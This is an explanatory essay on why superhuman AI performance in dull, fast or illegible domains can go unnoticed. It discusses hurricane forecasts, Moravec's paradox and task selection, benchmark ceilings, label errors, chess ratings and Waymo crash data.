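# Why superhuman AI performance in tedious, fast or unreadable domains can go unnoticed

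## What it means for a superhuman ability to go unnoticed

In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted the paths of storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center. The center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) put the model's average error three days ahead at 66.5 nautical miles, compared with 81.4 for the official forecast. Hurricane specialists noticed before the season was over, but AI hurricane models "finally hit the mainstream" only in October 2026, according to the meteorologist Michael Lowry (*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, 2026).

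AI systems now outperform people at many kinds of work, and some of that work draws little attention because it is dull, happens too fast to watch, or produces something nobody can judge by looking. Public opinion and tests of AI may regularly overlook strong performance at such work. This can be tested as the claim that, when two AI systems do equally well on an outcome measure, the one doing tedious, very fast or unreadable work is more likely to go unrecognised. An outcome measure is a score based on what happens in the world, such as profit, crashes or where a storm lands, rather than on anyone's opinion. The opposite error needs the same care, because a weak system can pass for a strong one when people cannot check its work.

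### How people measure what AI can do

A capability evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, and it usually produces a score. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that researchers can test different systems on the same tasks. An outsider can learn little from the score without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks under specified conditions. For example, a reader who learns that a model answered 80% of the questions correctly also needs to know whether specialists given a day would answer 60% or 95%.

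Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found a baseline in 146 papers and none in 305. *HumanVQA* (2026) covered 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text together. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 mentioned a time limit for the people taking the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of people who took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, how long they had, and any important difference between their test and the machine's. Without such details, readers of a system's score can't tell whether it has overtaken the best people at the task, or whether a celebrated victory came against hurried or unqualified opponents.

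### Better than whom, at what, and at what cost

A system is superhuman, in the strict sense, when it does better than the best people on a stated measure. Chess engines clearly qualify. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the best engines now have Elo ratings near 3,700, while the best humans stay below 2,900 and an average serious player has about 1,500. The Elo formula gives the weaker side an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, where d is the gap in rating, so a human rated 800 points below an engine would score about one point in a hundred games. This figure is rough because engines and people mostly play in separate pools, but the ranking is not in doubt. An engine's strength at standard chess does not automatically carry over to variants with other rules.

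In other domains, whether a system counts as superhuman depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. Researchers used to score programs that played old Atari video games on a scale where a random player gets 0% and a human baseline gets 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) argued that this baseline represented a beginner. Rainbow, a well-known program of the time, had a median score of about 200%, above the baseline but far below the human world records, which had a median of about 4,400%.

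CheXNet, a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, is a subtler case. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 images. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are positive) and recall (the share of positive images that are flagged). CheXNet scored 0.435, which was higher than three of the radiologists (0.383, 0.356 and 0.365) and the average of all four (0.387), but lower than the fourth (0.442). The paper described the network's level as "exceeding practicing radiologists". By the strict definition it was not superhuman, because one radiologist scored slightly higher, though the margin is too small to separate the two. CheXNet would beat nearly everyone in the whole population, because hardly anyone can read an X-ray.

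The test also had no independent record of who was ill, so Rajpurkar and colleagues scored CheXNet on its agreement with four radiologists, and each radiologist on agreement with the other three and CheXNet. If CheXNet had spotted a real pneumonia that all four radiologists missed, its score would have fallen. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) raises this wider problem of treating human labels as the truth. Unlike in a clinic, the readers saw only one frontal image, with no side view or patient history. A fair summary is that CheXNet agreed with radiologists somewhat better than radiologists, on average, agreed with the rest of the group, when everyone worked from a single image. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses pneumonia detection as its example of a "fallacy of composition", in which people mistake skill at one narrow task for general diagnostic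 competence.

The hurricane figures are useful because forecasts can be checked against what the storm did. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the model and the official forecast over the same set of forecasts, and even then, which one was more accurate depends on the ocean and the number of hours ahead.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, model | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, model |
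|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

*Average error in the predicted position of the storm's centre, 2025, in nautical miles.*

The model and the official forecasts were close on wind strength in the Atlantic, but the official forecasts were better at every interval in the eastern Pacific. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center's forecasters began using the DeepMind model in 2025. The model's lead on storm tracks is more impressive because the forecasters could consult it along with many others. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) found the model ahead again through early September 2026, by as much as 30% at five days, which makes it less likely that the earlier lead was luck.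 Lowry also noted that average error doesn't measure how steady a forecast is. Forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecast steady from one update to the next, because people plan evacuations around it, while the model's forecasts change more between updates.

Whether an AI's performance counts as superhuman also depends on the cost and time allowed. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark, well above the average of paid online workers. But it cost roughly $3,000 a puzzle, while a person could do one for about $5, so whether o3 beat people depends on whether cost is considered. Limits can also favour the machine. If a person has only one second to read each X-ray, most software will seem excellent by comparison.

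Careless comparisons between humans and AI can make a system look superhuman when it isn't, or hide the fact that it is. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined tests of language understanding and found no real evidence that the language models of its day were superhuman. It added that, without properly designed experiments, nobody could claim that humans were still better either.

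### What stands in the way of noticing

A domain is tedious when people have little interest in checking the work. Stock replenishment is a clear case. Anyone can judge whether a shop ordered the right number of tins of soup, but hardly anyone wants to check ten thousand such orders, so nobody watches a system that places them superbly. Reading chest X-rays is a borderline case. Rajpurkar and colleagues give an estimate of about 2 billion taken each year, and the thousandth normal one must be dull to look at, but the medical stakes still attract researchers and journalists.

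Speed hides a performance only if there is no record of it that a person can study slowly and understand. Some trading programs place and withdraw orders within a thousandth of a second, and a person sees little more than the account balance at the end of the day. A chess engine also calculates far too fast to follow, but anyone can replay its moves at their own pace.

Some output is illegible, meaning that a person cannot judge its quality by inspecting it. A protein sequence is a long string of letters, one for each chemical building block, and even a biologist cannot tell by reading it how well the protein will work. The hurricane model is a borderline case, because its forecast is an easily read line on a map but how it produces that forecast is opaque. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this opacity makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable".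 They can still see how well the model performs, because within days they can compare each forecast with the actual storm.

These barriers depend on how the work relates to the people who might look at it, not on how hard the work is. Several can apply at once.

### Who fails to notice

An ability can be well known to one audience and unknown to another, so a claim that it went unnoticed needs to specify who didn't notice it. The three audiences that matter most are evaluators of general-purpose AI, specialists in the field where the system works, and the public.

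Specialists recognized the hurricane model's ability within its first season, but the wider public took about a year longer. In August 2025 the Miami television station Local 10 published figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center, showing that the model gave the best forecasts of Hurricane Erin's track and strength for the first three days (*New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin*, 2025). Some of the public could have heard soon afterwards, since Michigan Public (2025) covered the model that November. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) advertised an extra day of warning and announced the model's open release in August 2026. The burst of national coverage that Lowry describes came two months later, after the model had correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would land in the Florida Panhandle.

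*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the leading international assessment, covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that handle many sorts of task, such as chatbots and the agents built on them. It excludes a model that only forecasts weather. That scope is reasonable, but a reader who took the report for a survey of everything AI can do would be misled. Computer Weekly also quotes the report's warning about an "evaluation gap" among general-purpose systems, whose benchmark results are a poor guide to how useful or risky they prove in practice.

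A miss is a case where an outcome measure shows strong performance that a particular audience's tests or beliefs leave out or underrate. Forecasters hardly missed the hurricane model's performance, and much of the public missed it only for a time. Evaluators missed it only in the weak sense that their tests do not cover it, which is a lesser failing than testing a system and getting the answer wrong.

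### Judging machines by human standards

Anthropocentric bias is one explanation for missed abilities. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes it as judging language models by human standards without justifying those standards, and refusing to recognise real competence that differs from our own. The paper distinguishes performance, how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, from competence, the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Researchers readily accept that a model can perform well without being competent, like a student who cheats. In Millière and Rathkopf's view, they seldom consider that a competent model can perform badly, like a well-prepared student who panics.

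The bias takes two forms in their account. One, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that failing a test always shows a lack of the ability, when some other factor may have caused the failure. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Limits on computation can also hide an ability, since a model that must answer at once may fail a problem that it solves when it can write out intermediate steps.

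Mechanistic chauvinism is the dismissal of a successful strategy because humans do not use it. Suppose a model adds numbers by a general method unlike the one taught in school. If the method works on new sums, the model can add. A giant table of memorised sums would not count, since it fails on any sum outside the table. The method should be judged by whether it generalises, regardless of whether it resembles a human one. Humans are the only undisputed example of language-driven thought, which could be a reason to use human thought as the yardstick. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a place to start looking, but not as a condition that a machine must meet.

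Both forms assume that somebody ran a test. An ability may also go unnoticed because nobody ever tests it, a possibility outside their taxonomy. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, criticise the assumption that researchers should measure models in human-like ways, often with exams written for people. If AI tests come from human exams, work without a human exam will tend to have no AI test either. This last step is an inference, but one can count how much work is left untested.

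### When misses would form a pattern

A few anecdotes cannot establish that superhuman abilities are systematically missed, because anyone looking for examples will find some. Misses would be systematic if the same audience overlooked abilities more often in tedious, fast or unreadable work than in work that people enjoy watching and can read, even when an outcome measure showed similar strength, and if this pattern held in several unrelated fields. A cause that predicted the misses in advance would strengthen the case considerably. Examples include a lack of tests for whole kinds of work, tests with a ceiling above which better systems all score alike, and a tendency, shown in experiments, to misjudge which tasks are hard for a machine.

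Several findings would count against the claim that superhuman ability is easier to miss in tedious, fast or unreadable domains. People might miss it just as often in domains like chess that everyone can follow. They might overrate hidden performance as often as they underrate it, which would make their judgments inaccurate but not biased. They might recognize superhuman ability promptly wherever someone publishes an outcome measure, as hurricane forecasters did. Or the AI's advantage might shrink when it is compared with proper experts who have enough time and the usual information.

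Every known case of an unnoticed superhuman ability is one that somebody eventually noticed, so a count of known cases leaves out any that are still hidden. That is a reason to measure more of what AI systems can do, but it isn't evidence that superhuman abilities can go unnoticed. If undiscovered cases counted as evidence, the claim could never be disproved.

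## Moravec's paradox and the tasks researchers choose to study

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, is the best-known rule about which abilities machines acquire first. If it holds, how hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to how well machines can do it, and people may overlook strong AI performance because they expect it elsewhere. Critics reply that the pattern comes largely from which tasks researchers find worth studying.

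### The original claim and the popular one

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) compares how well machines reasoned with how well they perceived and moved. In the early 1970s, laboratories attached cameras and mechanical arms to their reasoning programs. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, two computers at Carnegie Mellon University could play chess at the level of the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

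Moravec considered some kinds of thinking hard for machines too. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) listed common-sense reasoning among the hardest things to automate, alongside seeing and hearing. He later gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

The popular version goes much further and holds that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. Human difficulty and AI difficulty would then be negatively correlated across all tasks. A more modest version is that human difficulty is a poor predictor of AI difficulty, so the correlation is near zero. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) uses the paradox in roughly this modest way, as a warning against assuming that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard". It quotes the AI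 researcher Andrew Ng as suggesting in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought.

### Why old skills might be hard to copy

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. He argued that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection had time to organise large parts of the brain efficiently for these skills. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which is too recent for natural selection to have done the same. People fail to appreciate how impressive the older skills are, because everyone has them and they work without conscious effort. On his account, skills that feel effortless should be hard to reproduce in a machine.

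The evolutionary argument behind Moravec's paradox doesn't show that skills that feel laborious are easy to reproduce, though the popular version of the paradox assumes they are. A skill can be new in evolutionary terms and still be difficult for any system, natural or artificial.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, revised the argument for modern AI. He thought a skill's age alone did not explain how hard it is for computers to match. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore added selection pressure as a second condition. A skill should be hard to match if it is old and doing it better would have brought large gains in survival or reproduction. Communication does not meet the second condition, because a good communicator gains little in a species where everyone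 else is bad at it.

Erdil also argued that genes can't specify the brain's connections one by one. By his estimate, the human genome contains about 400 megabytes of information, while storing the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution must therefore have worked on the brain's general layout and its method of learning, and each person then trains the brain over a lifetime. Erdil put the brain's computing rate at 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, or 10^23 to 10^25 operations over about a billion seconds (some 30 years). Leading AI systems in 2024 already used at least that much computation and much more data. He concluded that where people still did better, the brain must have better algorithms, most likely for skills that had been under long and strong selection.

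Nobody can observe past selection pressure directly, so Erdil proposed estimating it from how much people's abilities vary. Strong selection should leave people with similar levels of ability, and people tend to call a task easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well. A large gap between the average person and the best, after equal training, would then suggest that AI will master the task early. For example, metabolic efficiency varies less among people than productivity does among mathematicians, some of whom may be ten times as productive as others.

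One reader of a repost of the essay objected to this measure on the grounds that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Another replied that gymnastics isn't an ancient skill as walking is, and that an ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only 4.5 times as long as the fastest runners take. A novice with 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to a chess champion. The reply is reasonable, but it shows how much the measure depends on how a task is defined. The range of human ability in "movement" is small or enormous depending on whether it includes gymnastics.

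Erdil predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, digital art and parts of management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. His prediction looks right so far. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) cites AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems in mathematics as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers. Robots, meanwhile, succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

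We can't tell from these outcomes whether evolution is the reason. When Erdil wrote, AI was already far better at coding than at plumbing, so his prediction was safe. He also expected AI to advance faster where training data were plentiful, and code is far more plentiful than recordings of plumbers' hands. Recent results from Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, suggest that data matter a good deal. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. The trials covered only tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, so the 56% isn't comparable with Stanford HAI's 12%. But if better data can help that much, a shortage of data may explain some of the difficulty that Moravec and Erdil attribute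 to evolution.

### The quadrants that researchers skip

In early 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan criticized the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, mainly on the grounds that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. But the sample is difficult to choose. Narayanan argues that when AI researchers say the paradox matches their experience, they are thinking only of problems that people in their field find interesting.

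He divides tasks into four quadrants by how hard they are for people and for AI. Playing soccer is easy for people and hard for AI, which makes it an attractive research problem, since human players prove that it can be done. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for AI, and companies invest heavily in it because it makes people more productive. The other two quadrants get much less attention. Tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, are overlooked even though programmers routinely solve thousands of them. Tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, are rarely discussed because nobody makes progress on them. If researchers consider only the first two quadrants, people and AI will seem to have opposite strengths.

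A version of this objection predates Moravec's book. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called it a "myth" in his history of the field (Newell, 1983) that higher reasoning is relatively easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals are very hard. He traced the myth to a split among researchers in the 1950s and 1960s. One group worked on recognising letters, speech and images, while the group that became the AI community worked on games, proofs and puzzles and thought recognition intellectually shallow. By 1971 the split was so complete that the main international AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. A success in recognition could then fall outside what the AI community considered its subject.

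Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had been impressed by 1970s programs that planned how to stack blocks, but they worked only in closed settings with fully specified rules. Reasoning in open-ended settings needs common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for AI. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning depends on much older abilities and is not a separate skill. If so, one can't treat reasoning as a recently evolved and therefore easy part of the mind.

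He thinks the paradox has done harm by encouraging people to believe that superhuman reasoning about science or government is imminent, and by reassuring them that robots will remain clumsy for a long time. He points out that researchers used to cite computer vision as a standard example of a hard problem, until performance jumped around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that jump already existed when Moravec published his book. A similar jump could come in robotics.

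His doubts about reasoning have held up less well. Early in 2026 he called AI that could replace human expertise in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, "still very much unsolved". He suggested that progress might be slow where a machine can't get quick, accurate feedback on millions of attempts, as it can in chess. Later that year, AI solved major open problems in mathematics. This is consistent with his explanation about feedback, because a computer can check a formal proof but can't reliably check a legal argument. But research mathematics is much broader than chess, so his wider view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth now looks wrong for at least one important science.

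### A correlation made by selection

To see how strong the effect of selection can be, suppose each quadrant has 100 tasks, and researchers study 90 from each quadrant they find interesting and 10 from each one they find dull or hopeless.

| Quadrant | Narayanan's example | All tasks | Tasks studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people, easy for AI | Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 10 |
| Easy for people, hard for AI | Playing soccer | 100 | 90 |
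| Hard for people, easy for AI | Searching the web | 100 | 90 |
| Hard for people, hard for AI | Picking hit songs | 100 | 10 |

When half the tasks are hard for people and half are hard for AI, as here, the correlation equals the share of tasks that are hard for both or easy for both, minus the share that are hard for only one. Across all 400 tasks it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so knowing that a task is hard for people doesn't help you predict whether it is hard for AI. Among the 200 tasks studied, 20 are hard for both or easy for both, and 180 are hard for only one. The correlation there is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which looks like strong support for the popular version of the paradox.

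The same selection can reverse a real correlation. Suppose instead that there are 150 tasks in each quadrant where people and AI agree and 50 in each where they differ, so the true correlation is +0.5. If researchers again keep 10% of the agreeing tasks and 90% of the differing ones, they are left with 30 agreeing and 90 differing tasks, and the correlation becomes −0.5.

This arithmetic shows that selection could create the pattern, but nobody has measured how strongly researchers favour the interesting quadrants, so we don't know whether it did. There is also no agreed way to count tasks. Adding two numbers could be one task or a separate task for each length of number, and splitting the easy tasks finely enough can raise the overall correlation. So the correlation across "all tasks" may have no definite value until somebody specifies a list.

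### Human and machine difficulty, measured together

Several studies have compared how hard the same tasks are for people and for AI, although each covers a limited range. Within a single kind of work, tasks that are harder for people are usually harder for AI too, which is the opposite of what the popular version of Moravec's paradox predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. Accuracy generally fell as questions became harder for people, but even the best models got some very easy questions wrong. Those models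 were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so their error rates are out of date.

How hard a task is for people is often only weakly related to how hard it is for AI. *RIDE* (2025) gave 2,000 mathematics questions to 35 models and found a correlation of 0.34 between people's difficulty ratings and the difficulty the models had. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* found correlations of 0.32 and 0.33 on two exams, using more than 3,200 questions from each. Correlations of that size leave about nine-tenths of the variation unexplained. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pooled studies of AI grading short written answers, found no reliable link between how much human graders disagreed on a question and how badly AI graded it.

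If human difficulty is only weakly correlated with AI difficulty, models can succeed on tasks that people fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles and compared them with three human judgments on each puzzle. Models generally did better on puzzles where more of the human judgments were correct. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong. The researchers examined these puzzles and found no single reason, though the model seemed better at producing and choosing among possible answers. Anyone who used human failures to estimate the model's limits would have badly underestimated it.

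Wang and colleagues gave 100 puzzles of five types to people and to three AI models. They measured difficulty by how long people took to reach a correct answer and how much text a model generated while reasoning to one. Within each type, people and models tended to find the same puzzles harder, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When they pooled all the puzzles, the correlations turned negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles took people the most effort and models the least, while mazes took models the most and were easier than average for people.

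This reversal explains how Moravec's supporters and critics can both point to real evidence. Moravec originally compared kinds of skill, and different kinds can rank in opposite orders of difficulty for people and machines even if harder examples of each kind are harder for both. The reversal also supports Narayanan's point about sampling, because Wang and colleagues chose five types of puzzle, and a different five could have given a positive overall correlation.

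Attempts at broader coverage still fall short of the test that Narayanan describes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by the demands they make, such as knowledge of natural science. The questions were all text and came from existing benchmarks, so they reflect the preferences of the researchers who built those benchmarks. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used results from school exams and cognitive tests to rate such questions by how many people in the world could answer them. They are more optimistic than Narayanan and argue that human and AI errors do correlate once difficulty is measured well. But they relied on a language model to estimate how the whole world would do, and left out questions that needed images.

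*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) covers the widest range of tasks. Jacob Schaal used AI models to score about 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations, based on written descriptions. The models scored each task on four factors drawn from Erdil's essay, including how much human performance varies. Management and science came out as most open to automation, and maintenance and construction as among the least. Nobody measured how well any AI system did the tasks, so the results show what Erdil's theory implies for the labour market but can't confirm the theory.

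### Which abilities a skewed sample hides

Selection can distort where AI's strengths appear to lie without making AI look weaker overall. In the example with 100 tasks per quadrant, half the tasks are easy for AI in both the full set and the set that researchers study. But in the studied set, the share that is easy for AI rises from 50% to 90% among tasks that are hard for people, and falls from 50% to 10% among tasks that are easy for people. Anyone who learned about AI from the studied set would underrate it at work that people find easy and overrate it at work that people find hard.

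The selection argument therefore predicts that researchers will miss machine ability at tedious work such as restocking shops, because placing an order is easy for a person and nobody writes research papers about tasks like that. People and machines can still perform very differently on a task labelled "easy for both". A machine can't be superhuman at tic-tac-toe, since any careful person can avoid losing, but a person who can place one sensible stock order may do much worse than a machine over ten thousand orders.

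People can't write a good protein sequence by intuition, so this task, whose output is unreadable, belongs with those that are hard for people. For those tasks, by contrast, the skewed sample of tasks that researchers study makes AI look better than it is. A real success could still go unnoticed, because people go on assuming a task is hard for AI until someone checks. Narayanan lists predicting stock prices as hard for AI, although some trading firms profit from programs that predict price movements over very short periods.

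Web search is a weaker example of missed ability than it first appears, because everyone who uses a search engine knows that it finds pages faster than they could, even if they don't count it as AI. It rarely comes up in discussions of superhuman AI because no person could look through billions of pages and people tend to think of a search engine as a tool.

Moravec's evolutionary argument may explain why people are unimpressed when a machine recognises a cat, but it doesn't cover dullness, speed or output that people can't read. Researchers quickly noticed the jump in computer vision around 2012, even though vision is the kind of skill that Moravec thought people take for granted.

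Narayanan thinks predicting AI's abilities matters less than adapting to those that already exist, because new technology spreads slowly enough to give society time to respond. He notes that Waymo had been testing driverless cars on public roads for more than 15 years before many people began to take them seriously. His approach works only if somebody notices an ability early enough to respond.

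## Why tests anchored to human performance stop measuring above it

Even when researchers test a task, the test may not show that a machine does it better than any person. People write the questions, which limits how hard they are, and often supply the answers that the test treats as correct. Neither matters much while machines are clearly worse than people. Once machines catch up, scores bunch together at the top of the scale, or the test counts answers that are better than people's as mistakes.

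### The ceiling

Suppose two systems take a 100-question test. One gets 1 in 100 questions wrong on average, and the other 1 in 1,000. The weaker system will get a perfect score about 37% of the time, and the stronger one about 90% of the time. On roughly one test in three, both will score 100%, and their scores won't show that one makes ten times as many errors as the other.

David Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that AI systems now get perfect scores on some of the hardest mathematics and programming contests, and so do the best human contestants. A system slightly better than those people and one far better would get the same score. A longer test would separate the two systems, but it wouldn't show whether either could answer harder questions.

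*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a question's power to tell the leading systems apart as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading systems, and φ is a curve that peaks when the two are equal. Questions that the leading systems all get right, or all get wrong, contribute almost nothing. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data, or how well developers have prepared their systems for it. As AI improves, a fixed test depends on a shrinking number of its hardest questions to tell the leading systems apart.

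The formula is an assumption, but the history of mathematics tests fits it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models took roughly three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The model Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, as soon as they came out.

Replacing a test that is no longer useful gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new software tasks that would each take a specialist 32 hours. Timing two specialists on each task would take at least 3,200 hours of work and easily cost a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

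When a model nears the top of a test, the first sign is often that its score becomes very uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. The test still gave a useful lower limit on the model's ability, but only a very loose upper limit.

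### Right answers marked wrong

A test can also fail at scores well below 100% if some of its reference labels are wrong. Suppose the labels for a set of yes/no questions are right 90% of the time, and a system answers 98% of the questions correctly, with errors independent of the labellers' errors. The system matches the label when both are right (0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2%) and when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%), so it scores 88.4%.

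Now suppose a person is right 92% of the time but shares half of the labellers' mistakes, perhaps because they all had the same training. Of this person's 8 points of error, 5 match errors in the labels and are marked correct. The person loses the other 3 points, plus 5 points where they are right and the label is wrong, and so scores 100 − 3 − 5 = 92%.

| Out of 1,000 questions | System | Person |
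|---|---|---|
| Right, and marked right | 882 | 870 |
| Right, but marked wrong | 98 | 50 |
| Wrong, but marked right | 2 | 50 |
| Wrong, and marked wrong | 18 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 98% | 92% |
| Score on the test | 88.4% | 92% |

The person scores higher than the system despite making four times as many actual mistakes. Of the system's 116 answers marked wrong, 98 are correct. A perfect system would score only 90% on this test, and scoring any higher requires repeating some of the labellers' mistakes.

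Label errors reverse the ranking only if the person shares some of the labellers' mistakes and the labels are fairly poor. If errors are independent, the score is LA + (1 − L)(1 − A), where L is the accuracy of the labels and A is the accuracy of the test-taker. With L at 90%, this is 0.1 + 0.8A, so better systems still get higher scores, and a person with 92% accuracy would score 83.6%. If the labels were right 99% of the time and the person still shared half of the labellers' mistakes, the system would score 97% and the person 92%.

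A system can also look better than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled the test. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a system that copied the labellers perfectly would score 100% while being right only 90% of the time. When a system disagrees with the labels, it may be wrong, so somebody has to examine the disputed answers before calling them signs of superior ability.

In medicine, later evidence can settle some of these disputes. Manheim imagines an AI that loses marks for detecting cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. If the patient develops a visible cancer a year later, researchers could discover that the AI was right, but Manheim doubts anyone would go back and check. An AI's treatment recommendations are even harder to check, because doctors would refuse to prescribe a drug they thought unsuitable, and nobody would find out whether it would have worked.

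### How chess escaped human judgement

Manheim asks readers to imagine that it is 1970 and they need a way to evaluate chess programs. The best-known program, Mac Hack VI, can win some tournaments but is much weaker than a grandmaster, so grandmasters could grade its moves. Their grades would have ranked programs well for decades, but would have begun to fail by the late 1990s because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the winning ones. About ten years later, all the engines were better than the best humans, and the grades would have been meaningless.

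Playing games was already a better test in chess, because a game has a result whether or not anyone understands the moves. Engines can also play each other once people are too weak to be useful opponents.

Elo ratings turn those results into a scale. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant such as 20 and the expected score depends on the gap in ratings. A player rated 200 points below the opponent has an expected score of 0.24, so a win adds about 15 points and a loss subtracts about 5. The calculation doesn't refer to human ability, so ratings can keep rising after people stop competing.

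Manheim says games between engines showed that chess programs did not become far better than the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue. A grandmaster who lost to an engine might not have known whether it was slightly better or far better.

This method needs a task that somebody can win, and most work isn't like that. If a human judge has to decide which of two essays is better, the contest depends on human judgement again. Even chess may have a ceiling, because if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, engines close to perfection would draw all their games with each other, and the results wouldn't show which was stronger.

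### A success made of non-events

Driving has no opponent, but performance can be measured by counting crashes. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, calculated in September 2026 that its cars had been involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the figures, which imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

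Nobody could see those 841 crashes being avoided. That is about one avoided crash for every 320,000 miles, which is more than an average American drives in 20 years. A regular passenger would probably never notice the difference, whereas anyone can film a robotaxi stuck at a junction. To see the improvement, someone has to count crashes over a very long distance and compare the total with a human baseline.

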